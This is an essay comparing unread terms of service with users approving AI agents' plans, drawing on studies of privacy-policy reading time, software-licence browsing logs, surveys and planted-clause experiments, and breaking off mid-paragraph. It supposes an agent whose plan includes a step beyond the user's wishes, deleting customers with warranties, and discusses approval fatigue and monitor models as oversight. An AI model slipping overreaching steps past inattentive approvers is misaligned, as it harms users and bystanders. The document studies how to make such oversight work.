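# Unread terms of service and the approval of AI agents' plans

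## What clicking "I agree" and approving an agent's plan have in common

Terms of service are the standard contract that a person must accept to use an online service. A privacy policy is a company's statement of what personal data it collects and what it does with them. People usually accept both with a single click, and critics have long complained that they do so without reading. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Some agents now ask for a similar click: they list the steps they plan to take and wait for the user to approve them. Researchers have studied unread contracts for far longer than approved plans. How well people's behaviour with contracts predicts their behaviour with plans depends a good deal on what the click is for.

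### Two screens

ClassPass sells packages of gym visits and fitness classes. *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes the company's sign-up pages as they looked in January 2020. One page had two boxes for the customer's name. Small grey type below them read "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy", with the two document titles linked in blue. A "Continue" button came next, and the customer could click it without opening either link. The terms included a clause that waived class actions and required any dispute with the company to go to private arbitration.

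Clickwrap, in the loose sense, means any screen like this one, where a click records acceptance of terms that usually appear only as a link. Courts draw finer distinctions. The Ninth Circuit reserved "clickwrap" for terms that appear in a pop-up with a button to click or a box to tick. It described ClassPass's pages as closest to a "sign-in wrap", which links to the terms without requiring anyone to review them.

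Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI agent to tidy her customer list and send out a renewal offer. The agent looks through her files and proposes twelve numbered steps, including backing up the list, merging duplicates and correcting postcodes. Step eight deletes every customer who has bought nothing for two years, and step eleven emails the offer to everyone left. A button marked "Approve" appears below the plan. The whole text fits on about a page and concerns her own records. She would refuse step eight if she thought about it, because some of those customers hold five-year warranties.

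Programming tools already have screens of this kind. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a "plan mode" in which it can read files and explore but normally cannot edit the user's code until the user accepts a written plan. The user can accept the plan, edit it in a text editor, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what is wrong. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, a manual page for another coding agent, describes much the same arrangement.

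### Approving a plan and approving an action

In plan approval, a person accepts the steps an agent proposes before work starts. With a permission prompt, the person allows or refuses one action that the agent is about to take. Many products have both. Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser for its user, lets people edit the plan at the start and stops for approval before an irreversible action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying museum tickets, where the user can change the plan so that the agent goes to the museum's own website, and later has to approve the payment.

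A permission prompt can contain the exact command, but it shows little of what came before or will come after. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Exporting a customer list is harmless, and so is emailing a file, unless the file is that list and the address belongs to a stranger. A plan lists both steps, so a reader has some chance of seeing the connection.

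A plan doesn't include the command itself. "Delete inactive customers" could become any of several database queries, and the shop owner approves the phrase before the agent has written any of them. More detail would help only up to a point. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that, in displays of agents' work generally, a list detailed enough to expose errors is too long to read comfortably, while a summary can hide what went wrong in the execution.

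Approving a plan can also determine how closely the user watches the rest of the job. In Claude Code, "Yes, manually approve edits" lets the user review each edit, while "Yes, and use auto mode" has a second AI model check later actions and block those it classifies as going beyond the request. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. One keypress may therefore accept twelve steps and remove most of the user's later chances to notice a bad one.

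### Planning, evaluation and execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) argue that separating an agent's plan from its execution helps the user. Someone who sees the plan first gets an overall picture of what the agent will do, and can then follow the execution step by step and intervene. The researchers also expect the separation to make the task clearer and reduce the user's mental load.

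Eric Drexler argues for the same separation on safety grounds. He contrasts an "open agency" with a single agent that plans and acts by itself, and whose plans may be unreadable and in effect secret. In an open agency, some AI models propose a range of plans, and others criticise and compare them to help people choose one. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and deadlines, while separate monitoring guides revisions.

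The argument is roughly that if one component writes the plan and another executes it, the plan has to exist outside both in a form the executor can use, so evaluators can inspect it before anything happens. Rejecting a plan at that stage loses little, since the models produce many plans and most are discarded anyway. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. No single component has to be perfectly trustworthy, because a bad proposal must also get past the evaluators.

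The weak point here is the word "inspect", because a person may not be able to follow a plan that a machine can execute. Drexler says only that plans may be readable by humans "with caveats". He also asks for several independent evaluators, but the shop owner may be the only one, and she is busy. If she approves the plan without reading it, the separation is still formally in place, but she has not evaluated the plan.

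Plans can also change after a person approves them. *Role Architectures*, a later restatement of the open-agency idea, lists updating the plan in light of interim results as one of the roles to fill. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves unclear what the earlier approval covers once a step has changed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan, and that designers keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for.

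### What the approval is meant to do

Human approval has at least three possible purposes, though people speak of it as if it were one safeguard. It can authorise the action, catch errors, and settle who is responsible afterwards.

The software blocks the agent's edits until the user clicks to approve the plan, and the click is all it requires. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes this as delegation, in which the user transfers her authority to the agent within a scope she sets. That authority can be broad. *Delegation Rights* (2026) notes that an authorised agent may read information, fill in forms, draft messages and coordinate long tasks inside the user's own account. The approval takes effect whether or not she read the plan. A moral philosopher might object that she has not really authorised step eight if she never saw it. Faden and Beauchamp (1986),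 in their history and theory of informed consent, distinguish understanding *that* one is authorising something from understanding *what* one is authorising. The shop owner knows that she is giving permission, but the software cannot tell whether she knows what she is permitting.

A person can also be responsible for something they approved without reading. For contracts this is close to settled practice, since courts generally hold people to terms they had a fair chance to read. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a sign-in wrap binds customers if the notice of the terms was reasonably conspicuous and they did something that unambiguously showed assent, whether or not they read the terms. ClassPass lost because its screens failed this test, though a dissenting judge counted three clear notices and three acts of agreement. The law is still changing. Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth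 Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, says the decision helped upend decades of law on such screens, and contrasts it with a later suit against the same company.

Approvals given to AI agents have a weaker legal basis. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, and that approving an agent's request in a chat application such as Slack changes what the agent can access, but has an uncertain legal effect. A logged approval still matters in practice, because when the warranty holders complain, the log shows who gave it, and inside a company that may be enough to decide who gets blamed.

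Catching errors is different because it requires attention. The plan may contain a plain mistake or overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond the task the user gave. To stop either, the approver has to read the step, see what it would do, know enough to recognise that she does not want it, and refuse. Clicking without reading catches neither, but it leaves the same record as clicking after twenty minutes' study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn of an "illusion of accountability" when people can see an agent's steps but cannot effectively verify them, and a log of approvals can create the same illusion. An organisation that mainly wants to authorise work and assign blame could be content with a system in which nobody reads the plans.

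### Nominal consent and real consent

Nominal consent is agreement recorded by a click from someone who has not read or understood what they are agreeing to. Privacy policies are a familiar example. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement as one click at the end of a long, opaque document. They contrast this with "demonstrably informed consent", a stricter standard from recent legal scholarship that requires whoever designs the consent screen to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the terms that matter.

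Most thinking about real consent comes from medicine. A standard list, in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, has disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent itself. European data protection law arrives at something similar by another route. The European Data Protection Board's guidance, EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), requires that consent to the use of personal data be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and treats it as invalid if any of these is missing. For the two screens, four conditions matter most:

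- **Disclosure.** The relevant facts reach the person before she agrees. ClassPass put its terms behind a link. The agent's plan is on the screen, though perhaps in a vague form.
- **Understanding.** She grasps what will happen. Legal language is the obstacle in one case. In the other it may be technical language, or a plain sentence whose consequences depend on facts nobody has mentioned, such as the warranties.
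- **Voluntariness.** Nobody coerces or manipulates her into agreeing.
- **A usable option to refuse.** She can decline without an unreasonable penalty. The EDPB's example of failure is a website that hides its content until the visitor accepts tracking cookies. A would-be ClassPass customer could take the terms or go without. The shop owner can strike out step eight and keep the other eleven.

On disclosure and refusal, then, a well-designed plan screen looks better than a sign-up page. Understanding is where the two may fail alike.

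Some philosophers would say that this asks too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a long dispute over whether consent is valid when a patient receives a good explanation but does not understand it. One side holds that it is, because the doctor gave the patient a fair opportunity to understand and deceived nobody. The entry adds that commerce generally demands less than medicine, and that in most transactions the law does not require a seller to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it. Customers may also have some right to be spared exhausting disclosures.

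That is a respectable defence of unread contracts, because it addresses whether the other party treated the customer fairly. It is a much weaker defence of plan approval as a safety measure, because an agent that gave the user every opportunity to read step eight will still delete the warranty holders' records if the user approves the plan without reading it.

### What has to be predicted

The question is therefore whether people will approve long plans without reading them well enough to notice a step they would refuse, and if so, whether that will matter more than it does for contracts, less, or as much.

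The expected loss from approving a plan is the product of four factors: the chance that the plan contains a step the user would refuse, the chance that she approves it anyway, the chance that no other safeguard stops it, and the damage if it runs. If, to use invented numbers, one plan in a hundred contains a bad step, users miss nine in ten of these, other safeguards stop half of what gets through, and the damage is £2,000, then the expected loss is £9 per plan, and skipping the reading may be reasonable. With the same reading habits but damage of £200,000, the expected loss is £900 per plan.

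Several features of agents could increase the later factors. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one high-level request may set off a chain of smaller actions across several services with no human present, and that withdrawing consent halfway through may not affect all of them. For example, an email that has already been sent can't be unsent. The same paper also discusses bystanders, who in the example are the customers on the list and never saw an "Approve" button. On the other hand, a user can inspect the agent's result and undo some of it, which is rarely possible with an arbitration clause.

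Most of the evidence concerns the chance that people approve a bad item unread. Some studies calculate how long full reading would take, while others record who opens the terms or survey people about whether they do. Planted tests give more direct evidence, because researchers insert a clause, command or step that an attentive reader should refuse and count who refuses it. Research on security warnings examines habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal as it is repeated, usually without consequence. The suspected counterpart among people who supervise agents is approval fatigue, in which they approve requests with less scrutiny as the requests accumulate. Economic theory offers reasons why not reading might be sensible.

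Most of this research is about warnings and contracts, including software license agreements. A plan is similar in length to a contract, and a heavy user may see plans almost as often as warnings. But a plan also describes a job the user has just asked for and presumably cares about. Logs from working agents show what users approve, but seldom whether they read it first. Experiments in which people review whole plans are the most relevant, but there are far fewer of them.

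## Calculations of how long reading everything would take

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, chose to let internet companies regulate themselves on privacy. Companies would publish privacy policies, people would read them and pick the sites they trusted, and competition would push companies to protect privacy. About ten years later Aleecia McDonald, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor what would happen if everybody read every policy. Cranor told her not to be ridiculous, according to *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017), but the two of them went on to work out the answer.

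### The 244 hours

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) multiplied the time it takes to read one policy by the number of different websites an American visits in a year. Both figures involved some guesswork, the number of websites far more than the reading time.

The reading-time estimates are based on word counts of the policies of the 75 sites that AOL's search users clicked on most in October 2005. The policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical rate for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes 10 minutes to read. The low estimate of 8 minutes uses the average length of the policies below the median (2,071 words), and the high estimate of 12 minutes uses the average of those above it (3,112 words).

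Nobody had published a count of the sites people visit in a year, so McDonald and Cranor estimated it from monthly figures. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, reported that in March 2008 Americans visited an average of 66 different sites at work and 119 at home. McDonald and Cranor assumed that 14 sites appeared in both counts, leaving 171. Multiplying by twelve would count a site visited every month twelve times, so they used weekly figures to adjust for repeat visits. People visited 40 sites a week at home, which would make 160 in four weeks if they visited no site in more than one week, but the monthly figure was 119, or 74% of that. The equivalent for work was 66%. Applying these percentages to the whole year gave 467 policies at work and 995 at home, a total of 1,462.

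| Estimate | Sites a year | Minutes to read a policy | Hours a year reading | Minutes to skim a policy | Hours a year skimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,354 | 8 | 181 | 3.6 | 81 |
| Point | 1,462 | 10 | 244 | 6.3 | 154 |
| High | 1,518 | 12 | 304 | 11.6 | 293 |

The point estimate comes to 40 minutes a day, when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't fit the rest of its arithmetic.)

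The site count is the weakest input. McDonald and Cranor concede that a discount based on one month may not hold for a year. The only check they found was a study of 25 people, all acquaintances of its researchers, who visited an average of 390 sites over periods averaging 105 days. Adding the home and work figures is also a problem, because Nielsen's average for all users, wherever they browsed, was only 105 sites a month. Starting from 105 and applying the same discounts gives about 900 sites and 150 hours a year. That is still an unreasonable amount of time to spend on privacy policies, so the argument holds, but 244 hours is only a rough estimate.

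### Skimming, and the price of the time

Few people would read a policy in full, so McDonald and Cranor also ran an online study of skimming with 212 participants. They excluded 44 as outliers, such as anyone who took five hours over a twenty-minute task. Each participant saw one of six policies, between 928 and 6,329 words long, and answered multiple-choice questions about it, including whether the site used cookies. The first question asked for the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines, so people had to get through the whole policy to find it. The skimming estimates in the table use only the time for that question.

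This was a deliberately low choice. For the policies of about 2,500 words, answering all the questions took a median of 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice as long as reading every word at 250 words a minute. At 24 minutes a policy, the annual total would be about 585 hours. Finding out what a document means for you can take much longer than reading it, even when the text contains all the answers.

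McDonald and Cranor estimated the national cost of reading privacy policies by assuming 221 million Americans online and an average wage of $17.93 an hour. They valued an hour at work at twice the wage, to include the employer's overheads, and an hour at home at a quarter of it, based on studies of what people will pay for leisure time. They estimated an annual cost of $3,534 a person and $781 billion nationally, with the national figure ranging from about $560 billion to $1.1 trillion. American online advertising, the industry behind many of the privacy worries, was worth about $21 billion in 2007.

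About four-fifths of the $781 billion comes from the 467 policies that people are assumed to read at work. The calculation includes that time for all 221 million users, even those without jobs. Counting every hour as leisure lowers the total to roughly $240 billion. The leisure part is only an estimate of what free time is worth to the people who would lose it, so nobody could collect this money.

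### What the total leaves out

McDonald and Cranor assumed that each person reads a site's policy once a year, but policies change more often than that. Wagner (2022) found in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* that roughly a fifth of sites altered at least one sentence in any given month between 2005 and 2017. McDonald and Cranor also left out the comparison shopping that the regulator had in mind, and they thought including it might double the cost. Accounting for other omissions would lower the total. Sites with the same owner may share a policy, and someone who worries only about credit-card theft can skip the policy of any site that never asks for a card.

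A bigger limitation is that the figure doesn't measure understanding. A person can read 2,514 words in ten minutes and still not know whether the company will sell her address. *The Privacy Placebo* (Guo and Wei, 2026) argues that neither the length of a text nor the time someone spends on it is enough to show that they had a real choice. Its audit of consent screens on 500 websites instead measures how much scrolling, waiting and clicking it takes to reach the first option other than accepting.

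The estimate also doesn't predict how much time people will spend reading policies. Cranor said in 2017 that she studies privacy policies for a living and doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them, "so a model that assumes consumers spend this much time is really unworkable." The estimate is therefore an argument against a system that relies on people reading. Whether a person should read a particular policy depends on what she stands to gain from it, which the estimate doesn't include.

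### Longer policies since 2008

Privacy policies have become much longer. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which covers more than 100,000 websites, reports a median length of 876 words in early 2009 and 1,522 in late 2019, an increase of about three-quarters. A fifth of the sites also linked to at least one other policy. Wagner, whose sample leans towards popular sites, found a mean of 2,159 words in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021, with jumps when new European and Californian privacy laws took effect.

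Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies up to August 2025 and found a mean length of 3,346 words. Many of these policies also refer the reader to separate documents on topics such as model training. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) reports a lower mean of 1,943 words for the policies of 91 online shops, most of which publish in both Arabic and English.

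Keeping the 1,462 sites and 250 words a minute, and changing only the length, gives these totals:

| Sample of policies | Mean words | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample of websites, March 2019 | 2,178 | 8.7 | 212 |
| Mostly popular sites, March 2021 | 4,191 | 16.8 | 408 |
| AI companies, up to August 2025 | 3,346 | 13.4 | 326 |
| Online shops, 2026 | 1,943 | 7.8 | 189 |

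The samples in these rows differ as much as the years do, so the rows can't be read as a trend. The fairest comparison is within a single sample. Wagner calculates 190 hours for 2008 and more than 400 for 2021, so on her data the reading time more than doubled. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, because someone who reads everything has to read the longest documents too. It can be much higher than the median. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), which covers American banks, gives a median of 769 words per bank and a mean of 1,572, because a few banks publish very long documents.

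The number of sites also needs updating. *Who reads privacy notices and why do we have them*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, cites a study by the software company NordVPN that gives averages of 96 websites visited a month and 6,900 words per notice. With McDonald and Cranor's discount for repeat visits, that comes to about 380 hours of reading a year. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of the research, still gives 181 hours as the minimum, the low estimate from 2008.

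The texts have become harder to read as well as longer. Wagner found that the average policy's score on the Flesch scale fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021. Plain English scores above 60 on this scale, and anything below 30 suits university graduates. The AI companies' policies of 2025 had a median grade level of 15.74, close to the end of an American university degree. A reading speed of 250 words a minute, typical of someone who left education after high school, is therefore probably too fast for these texts.

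These totals cover only privacy policies, and most services also have terms of service. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) measured the terms of 13 platforms in 2025. The terms ranged from about 2,100 words for Mastodon to about 7,400 for TikTok and Reddit, and most would take an adult 15 to 30 minutes to read. Reading all 13 once would take about four and a half hours. *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar, 2024) counted both kinds of document and found that 57 of 70 digital services required at least an hour of reading, and 34 required at least two.

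### The same sum for an agent's user

The method carries over easily to people who supervise agents. Their daily review time in minutes is

(permission prompts × seconds per decision ÷ 60) + (plans × words per plan ÷ 250).

The problem with the inputs is that every number in the next table is an assumption, including the 33 seconds per decision, although researchers have timed some decisions of this kind in experiments.

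| Assumed day | Prompts (minutes) | Plans (minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts at 10 seconds, 2 plans of 400 words | 3 | 3 | about 6 minutes |
| 100 prompts at 3 seconds, 5 plans of 400 words | 5 | 8 | 13 minutes |
| 100 prompts at 33 seconds, 5 plans of 400 words | 55 | 8 | about 1 hour |
| 300 prompts at 33 seconds, 10 plans of 1,500 words | 165 | 60 | 3 hours 45 minutes |

In the third row, the prompts alone take 55 minutes a day. Over 230 working days that is about 211 hours, within the range that McDonald and Cranor gave for privacy policies. The second row has the same number of prompts and plans but takes a fifth of the time, only because the user decides in three seconds, which is long enough to find the button and perhaps read a dozen words.

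Unlike a privacy policy, an agent is supposed to save its user time, which limits how much review makes sense. If each prompt takes 33 seconds to consider, reviewing an action that would take the user five minutes by hand uses up 11% of the time she saves. Reviewing an action she could do herself in 30 seconds takes longer than doing it. The share of time spent on review depends on how much work each approval covers, so a long job with a few large approvals can take proportionally less supervision than a short one with constant interruptions.

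This example assumes that the shop owner would need an hour to tidy her customer list by hand and that the agent's plan is 400 words long. She could read the plan in about a minute and a half, then answer 106 prompts at 33 seconds each before the agent took more of her time than doing the job herself. An agent that asked before merging each pair of duplicates could reach that number on a messy list.

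Tao and colleagues describe how AI services increasingly act as agents that call outside tools and browse the web. Such work can involve many more steps than answering a question. Review time need not grow in proportion if each approval covers more steps, but then there is more to check before each approval.

### Why reading speed is the wrong speed for a plan

The calculations so far underestimate the time plans take because they count only reading. "Delete every customer who has bought nothing for two years" has ten words, and at 250 words a minute the shop owner reads it in under three seconds. To find the problem, she has to remember the five-year warranties, or filter the list herself and compare it with her records. The time this takes hardly depends on the length of the sentence.

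McDonald and Cranor's participants needed more than twice the reading time to find answers that were on the page. Someone reviewing a plan often has to look for answers elsewhere, such as in a database or an old email, and may not realize there is a question to ask. Steps can also affect one another. A twelve-step plan has 66 pairs of steps, and although most pairs are harmless, the reviewer can't tell which ones matter without considering how each step affects later ones.

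Familiarity reduces the time she needs. She knows her own business, and if she has seen much the same plan every month, she may only need to look at what has changed. Some steps, such as making a backup, need only a glance.

Suppose ten of the twelve steps need only reading, but each of the other two requires her to spend ten minutes checking her records. Checking the plan then takes about 22 minutes instead of a minute and a half, and the number of prompts she can consider before the agent takes more of her time than it saves drops from 106 to about 70.

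## Records of who opens the terms, and surveys of who says they do

McDonald and Cranor calculated how long people would need to read every privacy policy, but not how many people read one. Surveys are an inexpensive way to find out, but people may misremember or prefer not to admit what they do, so logs of their behaviour are better evidence.

### One or two shoppers in a thousand

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tested whether enough customers read software license agreements to form an informed minority, the few careful readers who in theory force sellers to offer fair terms to everyone. They used browsing records from January 2007, collected by a research company that had recruited 92,411 American households to install a program that recorded the address of every web page they opened and how long they stayed on it. The working paper covers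 the 45,091 households that visited any of 66 companies selling software or giving it away online, and the 2014 journal version covers 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies. In both versions, only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for retail software opened the license agreement.

The hard part was deciding who counted as a shopper. People also go to a software company's site to find a manual, ask about a fault or watch a funny advertisement, and nobody would expect them to study the license. Bakos and colleagues therefore used three definitions, from loose to strict. The working paper gives these counts for companies that charge for their software, treating all of one person's visits to one company during the month as a single visit:

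| Who counts as a shopper | Visits | Opened the license | Share | Median time on the license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who viewed at least 2 pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% | 30 seconds |
| Anyone who viewed at least 5 pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% | 29 seconds |
| Anyone who began to check out | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% | 94 seconds |

The loosest definition of a shopper includes many people who didn't intend to buy, which makes the share of readers look too small. The strictest leaves out anyone who read the license, disliked it and went elsewhere. Bakos and colleagues also calculated an upper limit by assuming that the only real shoppers were those who opened the license or began to check out. That gives 49 readers among 3,577 shoppers, or 1.4%.

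Even these few probably didn't read much. The study counted a license as opened if someone stayed on the page for one second, so a mistaken click would count. The average license had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. At 250 words a minute, someone could read about 120 words in 29 seconds, or 5% of the text.

Shoppers could have learned about the terms elsewhere, such as from a consumer site or a technology magazine. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular sites of this kind. In 148,552 browsing sessions, they found three in which a shopper looked at anything about license agreements. Two of those shoppers were downloading a program that scans agreements for suspicious clauses, and the third was looking at a mock license.

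People paid a little more attention when they had some reason to be suspicious. Visitors to companies that gave software away opened the license in 42 of 11,010 monthly visits, or 0.38%, nearly five times the rate for paid software. Bakos and colleagues suggest that some people suspect a catch in a free product. Shoppers were also more likely to open the licenses of companies with lower revenues, perhaps because they trust big companies more. However, they opened the licenses of publicly traded companies more often than those of private ones, other things equal, which doesn't fit that explanation.

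### The license screen during installation

The browsing study covers only licenses that a customer could open on a website before buying and was free to ignore. Bakos and colleagues excluded companies that made customers agree to the license at checkout. The recording program tracked web pages, so it would not have captured a license shown during installation. In Marotta-Wurgler's earlier sample of 515 software licenses, 52% appeared only after the customer had paid. Some shoppers may have ignored the link on the website because they expected to see the license later.

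Installation logs suggest that they wouldn't have read it then either. Jeff Sauro, a usability researcher, had access to logs from about 2,500 people who installed consumer software and had agreed to give feedback to the company that made it. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, he reports that the median time on the license screen was 6 seconds, enough to read about 25 words. He assumes that reading the whole license would take at least two minutes, and estimates with 95% confidence that no more than 8% of users read it all.

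The 8% is a generous upper limit on how many people read the license. Two minutes is far too short to read one of the average length in the browsing study, and some of the people who stayed on the screen may have been away from the computer. However, a log of this kind doesn't show whether someone ignored a license or recognised it from the previous version.

These timings are more relevant to agents than the count of opened links. An agent's plan normally appears on the same screen as its "Approve" button, so the user has no link to ignore, and the one-in-a-thousand figure doesn't directly apply. The license screen, like a plan, also appeared in the middle of a task the person wanted to finish.

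### Moving the agreement one click closer

The American Law Institute, which drafts model legal principles, recommended that online software sellers place the full license next to an "I agree" button, hoping that more people would read the terms if they were easier to find. Marotta-Wurgler tested this idea in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011) with the same browsing data, this time for 47,399 households and 81 software sellers.

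Of these companies, 56 used a "browsewrap", a link to the terms that buyers could skip without agreeing to anything. Another 22 made buyers click "I agree" next to a link to the license. Marotta-Wurgler compared the two groups in six ways, using the three definitions of a shopper and counting visits either individually or by month. On average, the "I agree" screens raised the share of people who opened the license by 0.36 percentage points, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers.

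That average depends heavily on a few people. The six differences range from 0.04 to 1.32 points. In the largest, 3 of 205 buyers opened the license at companies with an "I agree" screen, compared with 4 of 2,786 at the others. The other five differences average about 0.16 points. The companies also chose their own designs, so other differences between them could have affected the result. When Marotta-Wurgler controlled for company, product and shopper, the "I agree" screen was associated with slightly less reading under the two looser definitions of a shopper, and had no statistically significant effect among people who began to check out. The true effect is clearly small, but it is unclear whether it is positive.

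She also measured how many clicks each license was from the normal path to a purchase, which ranged from zero to six. Bringing a license one click closer raised readership by 0.05 percentage points, or one more reader for every 2,000 shoppers.

Only three companies displayed the whole license in a scroll box beside the button, as the Institute wanted. Everyone who checked out there had the text in front of them, so Marotta-Wurgler could measure only how long they stayed on the page. The median was 65 seconds for single visits and no more than 94 seconds by any other way of counting. Shoppers also had to enter personal details in that time, such as a billing address or card number, so they can't have spent much of it reading 2,300 words of license.

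Marotta-Wurgler concludes that people skip the contract because they expect to gain too little from reading it, not because it is hard to get to. If she is right, displaying an agent's plan in full won't by itself get people to read it.

### The prize that nobody claimed for four months

Time on a page is only a rough sign of reading. PC Pitstop, a software company, tried a more direct check by hiding a reward in its license agreement. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) reports that the clause offered "a special consideration which may include financial compensation" to a limited number of people who read it and contacted the company. Four months passed before anyone did, and the company paid that person $1,000.

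The PC Pitstop story is weak evidence. Ayres and Schwartz take it from the company's own website and don't say how many people accepted the license in those four months, so readers can't calculate a rate. The clause also didn't specify a sum, so someone might have noticed it and dismissed it as a marketing trick. Experiments with planted clauses can avoid these problems because the researcher knows how many people were shown the clause.

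### What people say they do

Surveys that ask people about their reading habits find more reading than the records show. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) is based on a survey of 5,101 American adults recruited through random sampling of home addresses. Of these, 56% said they always, almost always or often click "agree" without reading privacy policies, 22% said they sometimes do, and 18% said they rarely or never do. In the same survey, 69% described privacy policies as just something to get past.

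In 2019, Pew Research Center found that 9% of adults said they always read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it, 13% said they often did, and 38% said they sometimes did. Another 36% said they never did, according to a summary by infoDOCKET (2019), a news site for librarians. A poll that year by SurveyMonkey, a polling company, found that 24% of people said they accepted terms of service unread every time and 32% most of the time, while 13% said they never accepted them unread.

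The newest figure is less reliable. PetaPixel's *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults by WhistleOut, a commercial site that compares phone and internet plans. The 40% in the headline is higher than Pew's 36%, but the gap is too small, and the surveys too different, to suggest that reading has declined.

The surveys and the browsing records are hard to reconcile. If 9% of people really read the terms every time, about 18 of the 205 buyers who had to click "I agree" should have opened the license, but only three did. The comparison is rough, since the surveys came more than a decade later and covered a different kind of document, but the gap is large.

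This is probably partly because people exaggerate. Most think they ought to read these documents. Axios' *Privacy policies are read by an aging few* (2019) reports that 87% of people in the SurveyMonkey poll say it is important to understand a privacy policy before signing up. Yet 53% of people who say it is important to understand the terms of service accept them unread every time or most of the time. In Dark Reading's *Americans Fed Up with Lack of Data Privacy*, Lee Rainie of Pew says his team doesn't check people's answers, and he treats the reported level of reading as "a high-water mark".

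Survey results also depend on what counts as reading. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes and experiences with privacy policies and laws* (2019) found that only 22% of those who read privacy policies, or about 13% of all adults, say they read them all the way through. The student surveys that Bakos and colleagues review vary even more with the wording. In one, 4% of law students who shopped online said they read standard contracts "as a general matter". In another, 60% of students said they would skim a contract or read parts of it.

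Some of the gap would exist even if nobody exaggerated, because surveys count people while logs count visits. Someone who sees a new privacy policy every week and reads two a year, say for a bank and a children's app, can honestly say that she sometimes reads privacy policies, but a log would show that she read 4% of them. She is also more likely to remember those two than the fifty she skipped. The same problem will affect any survey that asks users whether they check their agents' plans.

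### Would reading have changed anything?

The browsing records and installation logs leave little doubt that almost nobody reads a software license through in ordinary use. It is much harder to tell from them whether people would have refused a license if they had read it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, looked at the shoppers who opened a license and found that they were just as likely to buy when more of its terms favoured the seller. Perhaps these shoppers didn't mind the terms, but they were very few, and most had left the page before they could have reached the worst clauses.

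People who don't read a contract can still know some of what is in it. Ayres and Schwartz asked Facebook users what they expected to find in the site's terms. The users were right about many of the provisions but wrong about a few, where they expected better treatment than the contract gave them. The shop owner could guess most of her agent's twelve steps without looking, but not the one that deletes her warranty holders' records. A user who approves a plan based on such guesses will usually be right, but she will miss the steps that most needed checking.

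The logs also contain no evidence of harm. Marotta-Wurgler says her data can't show whether the licenses were unfair, since a seller may write reasonable terms to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. In her earlier sample, sellers who withheld the license until after payment didn't have more one-sided terms than sellers who disclosed it beforehand. So customers who didn't read the licenses may have lost little.

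Some harm may come later, when a dispute sends the customer back to the contract, and browsing records that stop at the checkout can't capture it. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how ordinary people respond to contracts that a seller obtained by fraud. Clauses that people had not read when they signed still had a significant and damaging effect on them once they discovered the deception.

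## Experiments that plant absurd or harmful clauses

Browsing records show who skipped the terms, but not who would have refused them after reading. Researchers get closer to measuring this by inventing a service and writing realistic terms that include a clause nobody should accept. PC Pitstop's hidden prize also tested whether people read the terms, but it gave them a reason to contact the company rather than a reason to refuse.

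An acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether people read a contract unless researchers plant a clause that people should refuse. If 93% of people accept an ordinary contract, perhaps they all read it and thought it fair. But if the contract takes away their first-born child, everyone who accepts it either missed the clause or had some odd reason for ignoring it.

### The child and the kidney

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could read its privacy policy or skip it with a quick-join button, and 74% skipped it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about 30 minutes to read. None of the students could skip the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. In a later essay,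 Obar gives a median of 14 seconds, enough to read about 60 words.

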